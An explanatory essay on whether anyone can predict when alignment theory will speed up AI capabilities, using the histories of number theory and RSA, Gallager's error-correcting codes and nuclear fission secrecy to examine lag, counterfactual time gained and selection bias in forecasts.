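# Can anyone predict when alignment theory will speed up AI capabilities?

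## What a prediction of spillover has to say

Alignment theory is conceptual or mathematical work meant to help make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend. It is part of AI alignment, a field whose researchers worry that people may build very capable systems without knowing how to direct them. Alignment theorists study reasoning, learning and agency in general terms. A good account of learning may also help an engineer build a system that learns faster. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can predict which accounts will have that effect, or when.

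### Capabilities, alignment and training

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them in specific conditions. It defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. In arguments about alignment research, "capabilities" also covers the methods that let systems do more, or do the same thing with fewer resources.

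A system can be capable and badly aligned. Levine's survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to move right. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent was still skilled at the game but pursued the wrong goal. Capability and alignment do overlap, however. People who write a chess program intend it to win, so a stronger program also does more of what they intended.

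Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest networks have trillions of them. A network consists of layers, each of which multiplies its input by some of the weights, adds constants, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

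Training means adjusting the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. For a language model the loss on one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If *p* was 0.5 the loss is about 0.69; if *p* was 0.9 it is about 0.11. The standard method is gradient descent. At each step the computer works out the direction in which the loss *L* rises fastest, written ∇*L*, and moves the weights *w* a small distance *η* the other way:

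*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*)

The optimizer is the procedure that makes these updates, and it has many variants. Developers first run it over enormous amounts of data (pre-training), then refine the model with smaller, more specific datasets and with rewards for desirable outputs (post-training). Capabilities can advance through improvements to the optimizer, pre-training, or post-training. For example, an optimizer that reaches the same loss with half the computing power is an advance, even if the finished model does nothing new.

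### What counts as alignment theory

Levine, for example, presents a theorem about two computer programs that can read each other's code. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and the theorem shows that both do cooperate. Logical induction is a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Singular learning theory, which began as a branch of statistics, uses geometry to explain why some models that fit their training data also predict new data well. Alignment researchers hope to learn from it which solutions training will select.

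A newer proposal, *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), builds on classical learning theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs before it performs well on new ones. The paper replaces the examples with "proxies", each a partial specification of what people want, and analyzes how many proxies a learner must observe to perform well on the wider family they come from. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes other theorists' attempts to establish what no alignment technique could guarantee.

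When researchers test an alignment method on current models, they can measure its side effects on capabilities. If a team adds a new reward signal during post-training, it can measure within days or weeks whether the model became more honest and whether it also became better at programming. A theorem about idealised reasoners gives researchers nothing comparable to measure. In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that the optimization algorithms then being studied at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon. MIRI was studying them to become less confused about ideas such as "optimization", and any engineering use would come later, through somebody else's work.

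The boundary between theory and method moves over time. Singular learning theory, for example, has started to become a method. Levine reports that researchers have already used its estimators to look for structure inside a language model with more than a billion parameters.

### Spillover, lag and time gained

Spillover is the use of a result for something other than its original purpose. The kind that concerns alignment researchers is the use of their work to advance capabilities, which *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls a capabilities externality. An enabling piece is anything else that must exist before people can use a result, such as hardware, data or a second idea. The lag is the time between a result's publication and its first practical use. The time gained is how much earlier that use came than it would have without the result.

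In *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, a contributor recalls that green fluorescent protein was discovered out of curiosity about how jellyfish produce light. Cell biologists later spliced its gene onto other genes to see where in a cell a given protein ended up. That use was a spillover, and gene splicing was an enabling piece. The contributor knew of no one else close to discovering the protein, so the discovery may have come much earlier than it otherwise would have. But several laboratories tried the protein as a marker at about the same time, so the first to succeed probably gained very little time over the others.

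A useful prediction of spillover has four parts: which result will help capabilities, by what route, when, and how much sooner than otherwise. "Alignment theory will help capabilities" includes only a very loose version of the first part, and no event could show it to be wrong. An invented example with all four parts is that by the end of 2030 at least one large developer will use a particular estimator from singular learning theory to choose its pre-training data, and that without the theory it would have had nothing equivalent until 2032. A reader can disagree with each part separately.

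The route deserves the most attention, because describing it draws on what the forecaster actually knows. Soares offers two comparisons. Interval arithmetic computes with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so that the user knows how large the error can be. It does not make the computation faster, and whoever discovers it runs no risk of speeding up the matrix multiplications on which neural networks depend. Probability theory cannot classify a picture on its own, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about it, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. The first comparison suggests that some results are safe to call harmless, since one can see what they do and that they do not speed up computation. The second is harder for forecasters, because probability theory contributed by shaping how several generations of researchers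 thought, and it is hard to see how anyone could have described that route in advance.

The last part of the prediction is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened otherwise. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the final chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that a discovery makes information arrive earlier than it otherwise would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the same test to AI products when it defines the marginal risk of releasing a model as the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

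Nobody can observe when a discovery would have been made without the people who made it, even afterwards, but past discoveries give some evidence. According to the LessWrong thread, Watson and Crick themselves said that rivals were within months, or perhaps a year, of finding the structure of DNA. Other scientists neglected Mendel's laws of heredity for decades before several rediscovered them independently, so his work may have gained the field almost no time, even though he was so far ahead.

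### A worked example

Suppose that a theorist publishes a result in 2016 and engineers first use it in 2026, when a new kind of chip makes it practical. If the theorist had never published, somebody else would have found the same idea in 2027 and engineers would have used it at once. The lag between publication and use is 10 years, but the time gained by publishing is only 1 year.

More generally, let *P* be the year of publication, *E* the year in which the last enabling piece arrives, and *R* the year in which others would have found the idea. If engineers use the idea as soon as they can, then

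time gained = max(*R*, *E*) − max(*P*, *E*)

where "max" means the later of the two dates. Changing one date at a time, with publication fixed at 2016, gives very different answers.

| Enabling piece arrives | Others would find the idea | First use | First use without the result | Lag | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2027 | 2026 | 2027 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 2026 | 2022 | 2026 | 2026 | 10 years | 0 |
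| 2026 | 2040 | 2026 | 2040 | 10 years | 14 years |
| 2016 | 2027 | 2016 | 2027 | 0 | 11 years |

The lag is the same in the first three rows, and a forecaster can't infer the time gained from it. A long wait for hardware usually reduces the gain because it gives other people time to catch up. The formula assumes that the result doesn't affect when the enabling piece arrives. But a striking theorem might prompt somebody to build the missing hardware, in which case publication would also bring *E* forward and the gain would be larger.

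In 2016 the theorist knows none of these dates and does not know whether anyone will use the result. Say the chance of use is 20 percent and the gain, if it is used, is one year. The expected time gained, meaning the average over many such results, is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 years, or about ten weeks. A more realistic forecast would split the 20 percent among several outcomes: a 14 percent chance of gaining one year, a 5 percent chance of gaining nothing because others find the same result in time, and a 1 percent chance of gaining fourteen years. The expected gain is then 0.14 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 + 0.01 × 14 = 0.28 years. Half of that comes from the 1 percent outcome, which is also the one the theorist is least likely to be able to judge reliably.

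How much a one-year speedup matters depends on the use and on what follows it. One contributor to the LessWrong thread imagines a science in which important discoveries must come in a fixed order, one a year. Making the 2025 discovery in 2024 would then bring every later one forward by a year. That seems right only while ideas are the bottleneck. If the next step needs a chip that will arrive in 2030 regardless, the earlier discovery doesn't make that step happen any sooner.

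### Counting the results that nobody used

Historical anecdotes are a poor source for the 20 percent, because nearly all of them are about theory that found a use. If engineers eventually use 20 of 1,000 theoretical results, the true rate of use is 2 percent, but a writer who collects surprising applications will find only those 20. Someone who takes 20 percent from the anecdotes and changes nothing else in the calculation will estimate the expected time gained at 0.28 years, when it should be 0.028 years, or about ten days.

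The same mistake spoils attempts to learn what useful theory looks like. Suppose that 16 of the 20 used results, or 80 percent, concerned learning from data. If 490 of the 980 unused results did too, then only 16 of the 506 results about learning from data were used, or about 3 percent. The topic still carries some information, since only 4 of the 494 other results were used, which is under 1 percent. But someone who looked only at the used results could mistake the 80 percent for the chance that a result about learning from data gets used, and conclude that such work is dangerous to publish.

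Selection also distorts forecasters' track records. Someone who called all 1,000 results useless would have been right 980 times, but people would later quote the 20 wrong predictions.

The LessWrong thread opened with a request for discoveries that nobody else was close to making, as models for researchers who want to make a difference. The answers suit that purpose, but we can learn little about how often loners are right from a list of loners who were vindicated. One commenter concedes that some or even most marginalised mavericks are crackpots.

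Unused results are hard to count. A theorem from 2024 that nobody has applied may simply be too new, so a fair count has to fix a period, such as ten years from publication, and leave out results that have not yet had that long. Some uses are also kept secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how companies develop most of the leading models, and a company that had built a theorem into its training code might have no reason to announce it. These hidden uses make the estimated rate of use too low, while relying on success stories makes it too high. The overestimate is probably much larger for theory in general, but that is less clear for recent work on neural networks, where the likely users are a few secretive companies.

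### Deciding before the effects are known

Researchers cannot wait for these counts, because they choose a problem years before anyone could use the answer and decide whether to publish soon after they have it. Soares thought it "very difficult to predict in advance" what a given insight might unlock, and MIRI began to keep most of its results private. Other researchers think publishing is usually right. The argument extends to more practical work. In *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a forum discussion about deliberately improving the capabilities most useful for alignment, one participant defends the plan by arguing that its capabilities externalities are small relative to the upside. The participant is unconvinced when critics merely name a less risky project, since that project will have its own difficulties and risks.

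To judge whether the harm is "small relative to the upside", we have to compare both the harm and the upside with what would have happened without publication. As *Superintelligence 29* explains, Bostrom's case for working on AI safety now is that its answers, unlike those to many questions in mathematics and philosophy, are worth much more if they come early. So an alignment result is valuable because it makes progress on alignment come sooner. If others would have found the result a year later anyway, publishing it brings both its benefits and its harms forward by only about a year. A researcher who discounts the harm because someone else would soon have made the discovery has to discount the benefit for the same reason.

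## Number theory and cryptography: a prediction of uselessness that failed

Number theory is the study of whole numbers, especially primes, which are numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. In 1940 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had worked on number theory for much of his career, published *A Mathematician's Apology*, a short defence of mathematics as a creative art. Hardy thought the subject had no practical use, and he found that comforting during a war. In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used number theory to build a system for sending secret messages, and similar systems now help secure the internet. Hardy's forecast was narrower than people tend to suggest when they quote it as badly wrong.

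### What Hardy wrote

Alan Cain, a mathematician, reprinted the essay with detailed notes in *An Annotated Mathematician's Apology* (Hardy and Cain, 2019). In the passage on war, Hardy wrote that no one had "yet discovered any warlike purpose to be served by the theory of numbers" or by relativity, and added the forecast that "it seems very unlikely that anyone will do so for many years." He did not say how unlikely, or how many years. In a magazine article that January he had also named quantum mechanics, but he left it out of the sentence in the book.

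Elsewhere in the book, Hardy called knowledge useful if it was likely to add to people's material comfort "now or in the comparatively near future". By that standard he judged number theory useless, but he conceded that "time may change all this". He pointed out that nobody had foreseen that physicists would use matrices and groups. He set no time limit on his boldest forecast, which was that no discovery of his "has made, or is likely to make" any difference to the comfort of the world.

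Cain argues that Hardy was wrong only about how likely the military applications were and how soon they would come. He collects twenty passages in which later writers misrepresent Hardy, for instance by saying that he boasted his work was useless or hoped it would stay that way. Cain finds neither sentiment in the book. Hardy wrote that no mathematician would regret an honourable application. The hope that number theory would stay useless is closer to a 1912 remark by another Cambridge mathematician, E. W. Hobson, who said that it had "never been soiled by any practical application" and wondered whether that would last.

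Some of Hardy's forecasts held up better than others. Government cryptographers in Britain had no workable scheme based on number theory until 1973, thirty-three years after the forecast, which most people would call "many years". The broader claim of uselessness failed sooner. Shortly after Hardy's death in 1947, engineers began to develop error-correcting codes, many of which use finite fields, systems of arithmetic that grew partly out of number theory. His claim about his own discoveries was already doubtful when he made it. Geneticists still use the Hardy–Weinberg law, which he published in a short letter in 1908, to calculate how common each combination of two gene variants will be in a population.

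Hardy also drew a moral conclusion, that "a real mathematician has his conscience clear". To support it, he needed a forecast that extended as far into the future as the harms he cared about. Neither the absence of a known use in 1940 nor a forecast covering "many years" was enough.

### The problem of sharing a key

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a key, such as a number or a table, which somebody had to carry from one to the other in advance. A network of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 people need 499,500 keys if every pair wants to talk privately. In *New Directions in Cryptography*, Diffie and Hellman (1976) saw this as a major obstacle to doing business over computer networks and proposed giving each person two keys. Anyone can look up the public key and use it to encipher a message, but only the private key will decipher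 it, and working out the private key from the public one would take too long to be practical.

They could define such a system but could not build a practical one, and they called the problem "still largely open". They offered a related method for two people to agree on a secret number over an open line. Both start from the same public base and large prime. Each raises the base to a secret power, divides by the prime and sends the other the remainder. Each then raises the number received to the same secret power as before and takes the remainder again. Both end up with the same number. The web page *Some Quotes* quotes a reviewer of the time who "was unconvinced" by their techniques.

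Researchers at Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency, had already been working on the same problem in secret. Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s the armed forces were struggling to manage huge quantities of keys. Everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secret communication required a shared secret. Then he came across a wartime Bell Telephone report describing a way to protect a telephone call, in which the listener adds noise to the line and then subtracts it. The listener needs no secret from the speaker, because the listener does the scrambling. One night Ellis asked himself whether ordinary encipherment could work in a similar way, and within minutes he had proved that in principle it could.

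His proof, which he wrote up in 1970, used look-up tables too large to construct. He left the search for a practical version to others because of what he called "the weakness of my number theory". In November 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found one. In the method described in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), the receiver multiplies two large primes and gives the product to the sender. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out the method of agreeing on a secret number. GCHQ disclosed none of this until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, and Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of it.

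Rivest, Shamir and Adleman write in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems* that Diffie and Hellman's article prompted them to look for a practical system. The system they found in 1977, now called RSA after their initials, is a slightly more general version of Cocks's.

### RSA with small primes

Let φ(*n*) be the number of integers from 1 to *n* that share no factor with *n* except 1. Leonhard Euler proved the old theorem in the eighteenth century: if *M* and *n* share no factor except 1, then *M* raised to the power φ(*n*) leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*. A century earlier, Pierre de Fermat had stated the case in which *n* is prime. When *n* is the product of two different primes *p* and *q*, φ(*n*) = (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

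Suppose that Alice wants to receive secret messages.

1. She picks the primes 3 and 11 and multiplies them to get *n* = 33. Then φ(33) = 2 × 10 = 20.
2. She picks two numbers whose product is one more than a multiple of 20, such as 3 and 7, since 3 × 7 = 21. She publishes 33 and 3, and keeps 7 to herself.
3. Bob wants to send her the number 4. He computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends her the remainder, 31.
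4. Alice computes 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which is Bob's message.

Euler's theorem explains the last step. Dividing 4³ by 33 leaves remainder 31, so 31⁷ leaves the same remainder as 4²¹, which is 4²⁰ × 4. By the theorem, 4²⁰ leaves remainder 1, so 4²¹ leaves remainder 4. The same argument works for every message that shares no factor with 33, and a small addition extends it to the rest.

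An eavesdropper who knows 33 and 3 needs Alice's 7. He can find it by factoring 33 into 3 and 11, computing 20, and then looking for the number that pairs with 3. Finding 20 another way would be no easier than factoring 33, because anyone who knows 33 and 20 can recover the primes, as Rivest and colleagues show. The primes add up to 33 − 20 + 1 = 14 and multiply to 33, so they must be 3 and 11.

Anyone can factor 33, so real keys use much larger primes. On a computer that performed a million operations a second, the fastest method Rivest and colleagues knew would take about four hours to factor a 50-digit number and 3.8 billion years to factor a 200-digit number. They could not prove that no faster method existed, or that an attacker had to factor *n* to break the code. Their evidence that factoring was hard was that famous mathematicians, including Fermat, had worked on it for three hundred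 years without finding a fast method.

Hardy had always granted that the elementary parts of mathematics are useful, but in presenting RSA, Rivest and colleagues also used the prime number theorem, which he had picked out as an example of a deep result. The theorem describes how common primes are, and they used it to estimate that a user would have to test about 115 odd numbers to find a 100-digit prime. The test they recommended for each candidate uses the law of quadratic reciprocity, which Hardy thought beautiful. One could still defend him by saying that RSA needs only simple parts of number theory, since a programmer could have kept trying numbers without knowing how long it would take.

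### What was missing in 1940

Number theory was ready long before anything else that RSA needed.

| Enabling piece | When it arrived | What an expert could have known about it in 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap digital computers | By the 1970s | That machines might one day do very long calculations |
| Networks on which strangers do business | From the 1970s | Very little |
| The idea of a public key | 1970 in secret, 1976 in public | That it seemed impossible |
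| A theory of how hard computations are | 1960s and 1970s | That nobody could factor large numbers quickly |
| Fast tests for large primes | 1970s | That some shortcuts existed |

The method needs computers because deciphering one block of a message with a 200-digit key can take about 1,300 multiplications of 200-digit numbers. Done by hand, each of these takes 40,000 single-digit multiplications, so one block takes more than 50 million, not counting the divisions. In 1940 Hardy could have written that if machines ever did such calculations quickly, somebody might find a use for large primes. Codes would have been a sensible guess, because factoring was known to be hard and armies wanted to keep their messages secret.

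He could hardly have described the route, because nobody had thought of a public key. Ellis's account is good evidence of this. Ellis was a professional cryptographer who knew about the armed forces' trouble with keys, and he still saw "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible". Once he had asked the right question, the proof took him minutes. A forecaster who had listed the public key among the missing pieces would already have made most of Ellis's discovery.

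Prediction became much easier as researchers worked out what a practical system required. In 1970 Ellis could specify exactly what such a system had to do, and Cocks found one less than four years later. Diffie and Hellman published their description in November 1976, and Rivest and colleagues had a system that fit it by the following April. By late 1976 one could reasonably have expected a practical system within a few years, and number theory was an obvious place to look, since Diffie and Hellman's own method used it.

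### What a delay in number theory would have changed

RSA came more than two centuries after Euler's theorem, a far longer lag than the average in mathematics, but having the theorem so early probably did not bring RSA any sooner. If we count the public-key idea as the last piece RSA needed, that piece became public in 1976. Had Euler never lived and somebody else proved the theorem in 1900, or even in 1950, Rivest and colleagues would still have had it in time. They did not strictly need Euler's theorem either, since their full proof applies Fermat's little theorem to each prime separately.

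Delaying all of number theory by fifty years would not have mattered either. Mathematicians in 1976 would have known what they actually knew in 1926, which included both theorems, quadratic reciprocity and the prime number theorem. A much longer delay would have mattered, because Rivest and colleagues would have had no record of failed attempts at factoring to give them confidence in their system, and GCHQ might have had nobody who could find the working method that Ellis could not.

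Even then, people might have had a clumsier kind of public-key cryptography. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle had devised a way to agree on a key without number theory, in which one party sends the other a large number of possible keys. According to Diffie and Hellman, if the two parties could exchange only a million bits to set up a key, an eavesdropper would have to do about 10,000 times as much work as they did. That was too little protection for most purposes, but cheap, fast data links could have raised the ratio to a million or more.

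Hardy was wrong to think that number theory would stay useless, but we can't trace any harm through cryptography to his choice to work on it. Without his work, RSA would almost certainly have arrived in the same year.

Cocks's note is a different case, because most of what the method needed already existed in 1973. If GCHQ had published the note, others could have had the method up to three years and four months earlier. GCHQ itself seems to have gained little from the head start. Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret* reports that the agency hesitated to use the method because it was unsure whether the method was foolproof.

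### Gallager's codes: a known use and an unknown date

In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that people can send messages over a noisy line with almost no errors if they add enough redundancy. He also worked out the highest rate at which this is possible, now called the Shannon limit, and proved that codes close to the limit exist, but he did not show how to find them. Costello and Forney explain in *Channel Coding* that finding practical ones was the field's central objective for the next half century. Robert Gallager was pursuing that objective when he introduced low-density parity-check codes in his 1960 MIT doctoral thesis, so their intended use was clear from the start.

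The sender adds extra bits to the message so that certain groups of bits always have an even sum. Each rule is a parity check, and "low density" means each check involves only a few bits. The receiver uses the checks to correct doubtful bits. Suppose bits 1, 2 and 4 must have an even sum, and so must bits 3, 4 and 6. Bit 4 looks like a 1, but with only 60 percent confidence because the line is noisy. Bits 1 and 2 look like 1s and bits 3 and 6 look like 0s, each with 90 percent confidence.

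If the readings of bits 1 and 2 are both right or both wrong, bit 4 must be 0. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The other check also points to 0 with probability 0.82. Treating the errors as independent, the receiver combines both checks with the original reading:

odds that bit 4 is 0 = (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.82 / 0.18)² ≈ 13.8

That is a probability of about 93 percent, so the receiver changes its guess from 1 to 0. It does the same for every other bit, feeds the new confidences back in and repeats until all the checks hold or it stops without a solution. The method can go wrong when a bit's own reading returns to it through a short loop of checks and is counted as new evidence. In an MIT News article, MIT engineer David Forney compared this to a rumour that people start to believe after hearing it repeatedly from the same few others. Gallager designed his codes to make short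 loops rare.

Engineers largely ignored the codes for more than thirty years. MIT News says this was because decoding them was too complicated for 1960s technology. But MacKay and Neal, who reinvented the codes while working on something similar, concluded in *Near Shannon Limit Performance of Low Density Parity Check Codes* (1996) that people could have decoded them thirty-five years earlier. They suggest that engineers had assumed a rival design was better in practice.

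Both explanations are probably partly right. MacKay and Neal's decoder needed about 800 operations per bit, so a fast computer of the early 1960s, running 100,000 operations a second, would have decoded about 125 bits a second. That was enough to test a code in a laboratory. But modems of the early 1980s carried 9,600 bits a second, and keeping up with one would have taken nearly 8 million operations a second. Slow hardware therefore explains why nobody put the codes into telephones in 1965, but not why so few people studied them.

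Interest in Gallager's codes returned after 1993, when Claude Berrou and Alain Glavieux presented turbo codes, which also work by repeated guessing and came very close to the Shannon limit. Other researchers did not believe the results at first but soon confirmed them, and while trying to explain them found that Gallager's codes were at least as good. *LDPC Codes*, part of an online series on coding theory, lists satellite television, Ethernet, Wi-Fi and 5G among the standards that now include Gallager's codes. The satellite standard dates from 2005, the Ethernet one from 2006, the Wi-Fi one from 2009 and the first full 5G standard from 2018. In 5G, the codes do a job that turbo codes did in earlier mobile networks, as ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes* describes.

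Gallager had only "a little bit of an inkling" of how good the codes were, but a forecaster in 1962 could have named the result, its use and most of the steps between them. The date depended largely on computing costs, so the forecaster could have worked out how fast a decoder had to be and watched for chips that were fast enough. A forecaster in number theory in 1940 had nothing comparable to watch for, because the use was unknown. Alignment theorists can be in either position. Someone who develops an estimator for studying neural networks can at least list the jobs it might do in training, while someone who proves a theorem about idealised reasoners may be unable to name any uses for it.

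Gallager knew what his codes were for, but discovering them early did not bring them into use much sooner. The satellite standard came 45 years after his thesis. By 1996, nine years before that standard, MacKay and Neal had rediscovered the codes. His work could have brought the codes into use three years sooner if cheap enough chips existed by 1993, but it saved no time if the chips came after 1996.

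## Nuclear fission: a prediction that was right, and the attempt to keep results secret

When Hardy wrote in 1940 that nobody had found a warlike use for relativity, physicists in several countries were already studying uranium with bombs in mind. They used Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² to calculate how much energy uranium could release. One of them, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, had expected something like this since 1933, when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. That was more than five years before anyone found a material in which it would work. He spent much of 1939 and 1940 trying to stop his colleagues from publishing their results.

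### Rutherford's objection and Szilard's answer

An atom has a small, heavy nucleus made of protons, which carry a positive charge, and neutrons, which carry none. By the 1920s physicists could calculate that nuclei hold far more energy than any fuel, but they did not know how to release it at will. In 1932 two of Ernest Rutherford's colleagues at Cambridge split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit of energy for single particles), but only about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus. If the machine gave every proton a million electron volts, it used almost six million times as much energy as the splits released.

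In September 1933, Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine" (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, *Nuclear Fission*, 1986). He was right about the means then available. In January 1936 he granted that neutrons opened up new possibilities, if somebody could find an efficient way to produce slow ones in quantity.

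Szilard, who had fled Germany that spring, read a newspaper report of the 1933 speech and later recalled that the answer came to him as he crossed a London street. A nucleus repels protons, because both are positively charged, but not neutrons. If some element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could strike two more nuclei, which would give out four, and so on. Such a chain reaction would supply its own projectiles, so nobody would need to spend energy accelerating them.

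Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and had the British government keep it secret. Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard warned officials of a small but real chance of explosives "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs". The historian Alex Wellerstein told MIRI in a 2014 interview that physicists had begun using patents to control their work and return any profits to science, but that secret patents were unusual.

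### The missing element

The leading British physicists thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work, and Weart notes that they were right about the versions he was then considering. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test every element but could not find anyone willing to pay for it. By December 1938 he had also ruled out indium, and he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

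That same month in Berlin, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. A barium nucleus is little more than half as heavy as a uranium nucleus. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split into two large pieces and that each split released about 200 million electron volts. Frisch named the process fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cabled London to disregard his letter.

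He was right about the route but could not name the element or the date. He had thought harder about chain reactions than any other physicist, yet he gave up on his patent in the same month as the discovery that made it valuable.

His colleagues had good reasons for doubt. In every nuclear reaction they knew, the nucleus lost only a small piece, and Badash and colleagues argue that no scientist was prepared to believe it could lose a large one. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had done much to explain the atom, said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become". Yet Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 and had mistaken the fragments for new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus was breaking up, but she offered no proof and had little influence.

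The Soviet physicist Lev Landau made perhaps the best forecast of the period. In 1934 he said that atomic energy looked hopeless with charged particles, but that if somebody found a neutron-triggered reaction that released more neutrons, "one is all set". He described what to look for without claiming that it existed.

Once physicists knew about fission, a chain reaction was easy to think of. The philosopher Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, reports that Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California all saw the possibility within about a week of one another. Szilard's five-year lead therefore probably brought the chain reaction forward by very little, though it gave him time to think about the consequences.

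### One number to measure

Let *ν* be the average number of neutrons that one fission releases, and *p* the chance that each of them causes another fission. The multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes:

*k* = *ν* × *p*

If *k* is 0.9, then 1,000 fissions cause 900 more, those cause 810, and after 100 steps the reaction has died out. If *k* is 1.1, the 1,000 grow to almost 14 million in 100 steps. A reactor running at constant power keeps *k* at 1. A bomb needs a much higher value, because the reaction has to finish before the heat blows the uranium apart. With *k* at 2, a single fission starts a chain that splits nearly a kilogram of uranium within 80 steps.

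At the start of 1939 nobody knew *ν*, the average number of neutrons released per fission. If it was below 1, no arrangement of uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard, by then in New York, borrowed $2,000 to rent radium as a neutron source. On 3 March, in a single afternoon at Columbia University, he and Walter Zinn saw that fission releases neutrons. Fermi, who had moved to Columbia, found the same with his team, as did Joliot-Curie's group in Paris.

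The Columbia physicists put *ν* at about 2, which meant that at least half the neutrons would have to cause another fission. The French estimate was 3.5, which lowered the requirement to 29 percent. The true value is about 2.5, which makes the requirement 40 percent, so the French estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was.

Bohr still doubted that anyone could build a bomb. In February he had worked out that slow neutrons split mainly uranium-235, a lighter isotope that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Isotopes of an element are chemically almost identical, so chemists could not separate uranium-235 by ordinary means. In April he told colleagues at Princeton that "it would take the entire efforts of a country to make a bomb."

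He was nearly right about the work involved. Ord estimates that separating isotopes took about 60 percent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, which employed some 125,000 people at its peak. But even in 1944, its most expensive year, the programme cost only about 0.4 percent of national output, which the United States was willing to pay in wartime. Physicists also found ways to reduce the work. In spring 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of uranium-235, where others had assumed tons. Others realised that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, a new element that also works in a bomb and that chemists can separate from the uranium.

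### The appeal to Paris

In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. In early 1939 he put the idea to Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, by which he meant 10 percent. Their colleague I. I. Rabi answered that 10 percent is not remote if we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while he took it to mean preparing for it. A more precise forecast would not have settled their disagreement.

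After both Columbia experiments had found neutrons, Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to delay publication. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to establish who had been first, and asked the editor not to print them yet. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose the same arrangement. Leading physicists in Britain and a rival group in Washington agreed to it.

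Joliot-Curie's team had already announced in *Nature* on 18 March that fission releases neutrons, but not how many. Weart describes why the team refused to wait. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. He and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. If they were not first to publish, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, and they expected nuclear power long before any bomb. They also thought that copies passed around four countries would reach Germany anyway. A news release had added to the pressure by wrongly suggesting that the Washington group had already published the same discovery. The team's final cable read, in part, "my opinion is to publish now", and Columbia then released its papers too.

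The French estimate of 3.5 appeared in *Nature* on 22 April. Two days later the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. On 26 April a British minister asked for help in securing Belgian uranium, and on 29 April German officials met and decided to collect all the uranium in the country. Both Weart and Badash et al. trace these steps to the French paper.

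It is harder to say how much time the paper saved the German programme. Weart thinks few laboratories could have done the experiment, which suggests a real delay if everyone had kept their results secret. But German physicists knew about fission and could see why neutrons mattered, so the delay might have been only months. The British would have started later as well.

### The American arrangement of 1940

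After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. The US government let the physicists decide whether to publish. Szilard held back a paper on reactor design in February 1940. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who did the same, since they had not yet established their reputations.

In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce what we now call plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication, and Weart thinks the paper could have been an essential clue for the Germans. According to Ord, however, German physicists worked out the idea for themselves in July, so the paper could have saved them about two months at most.

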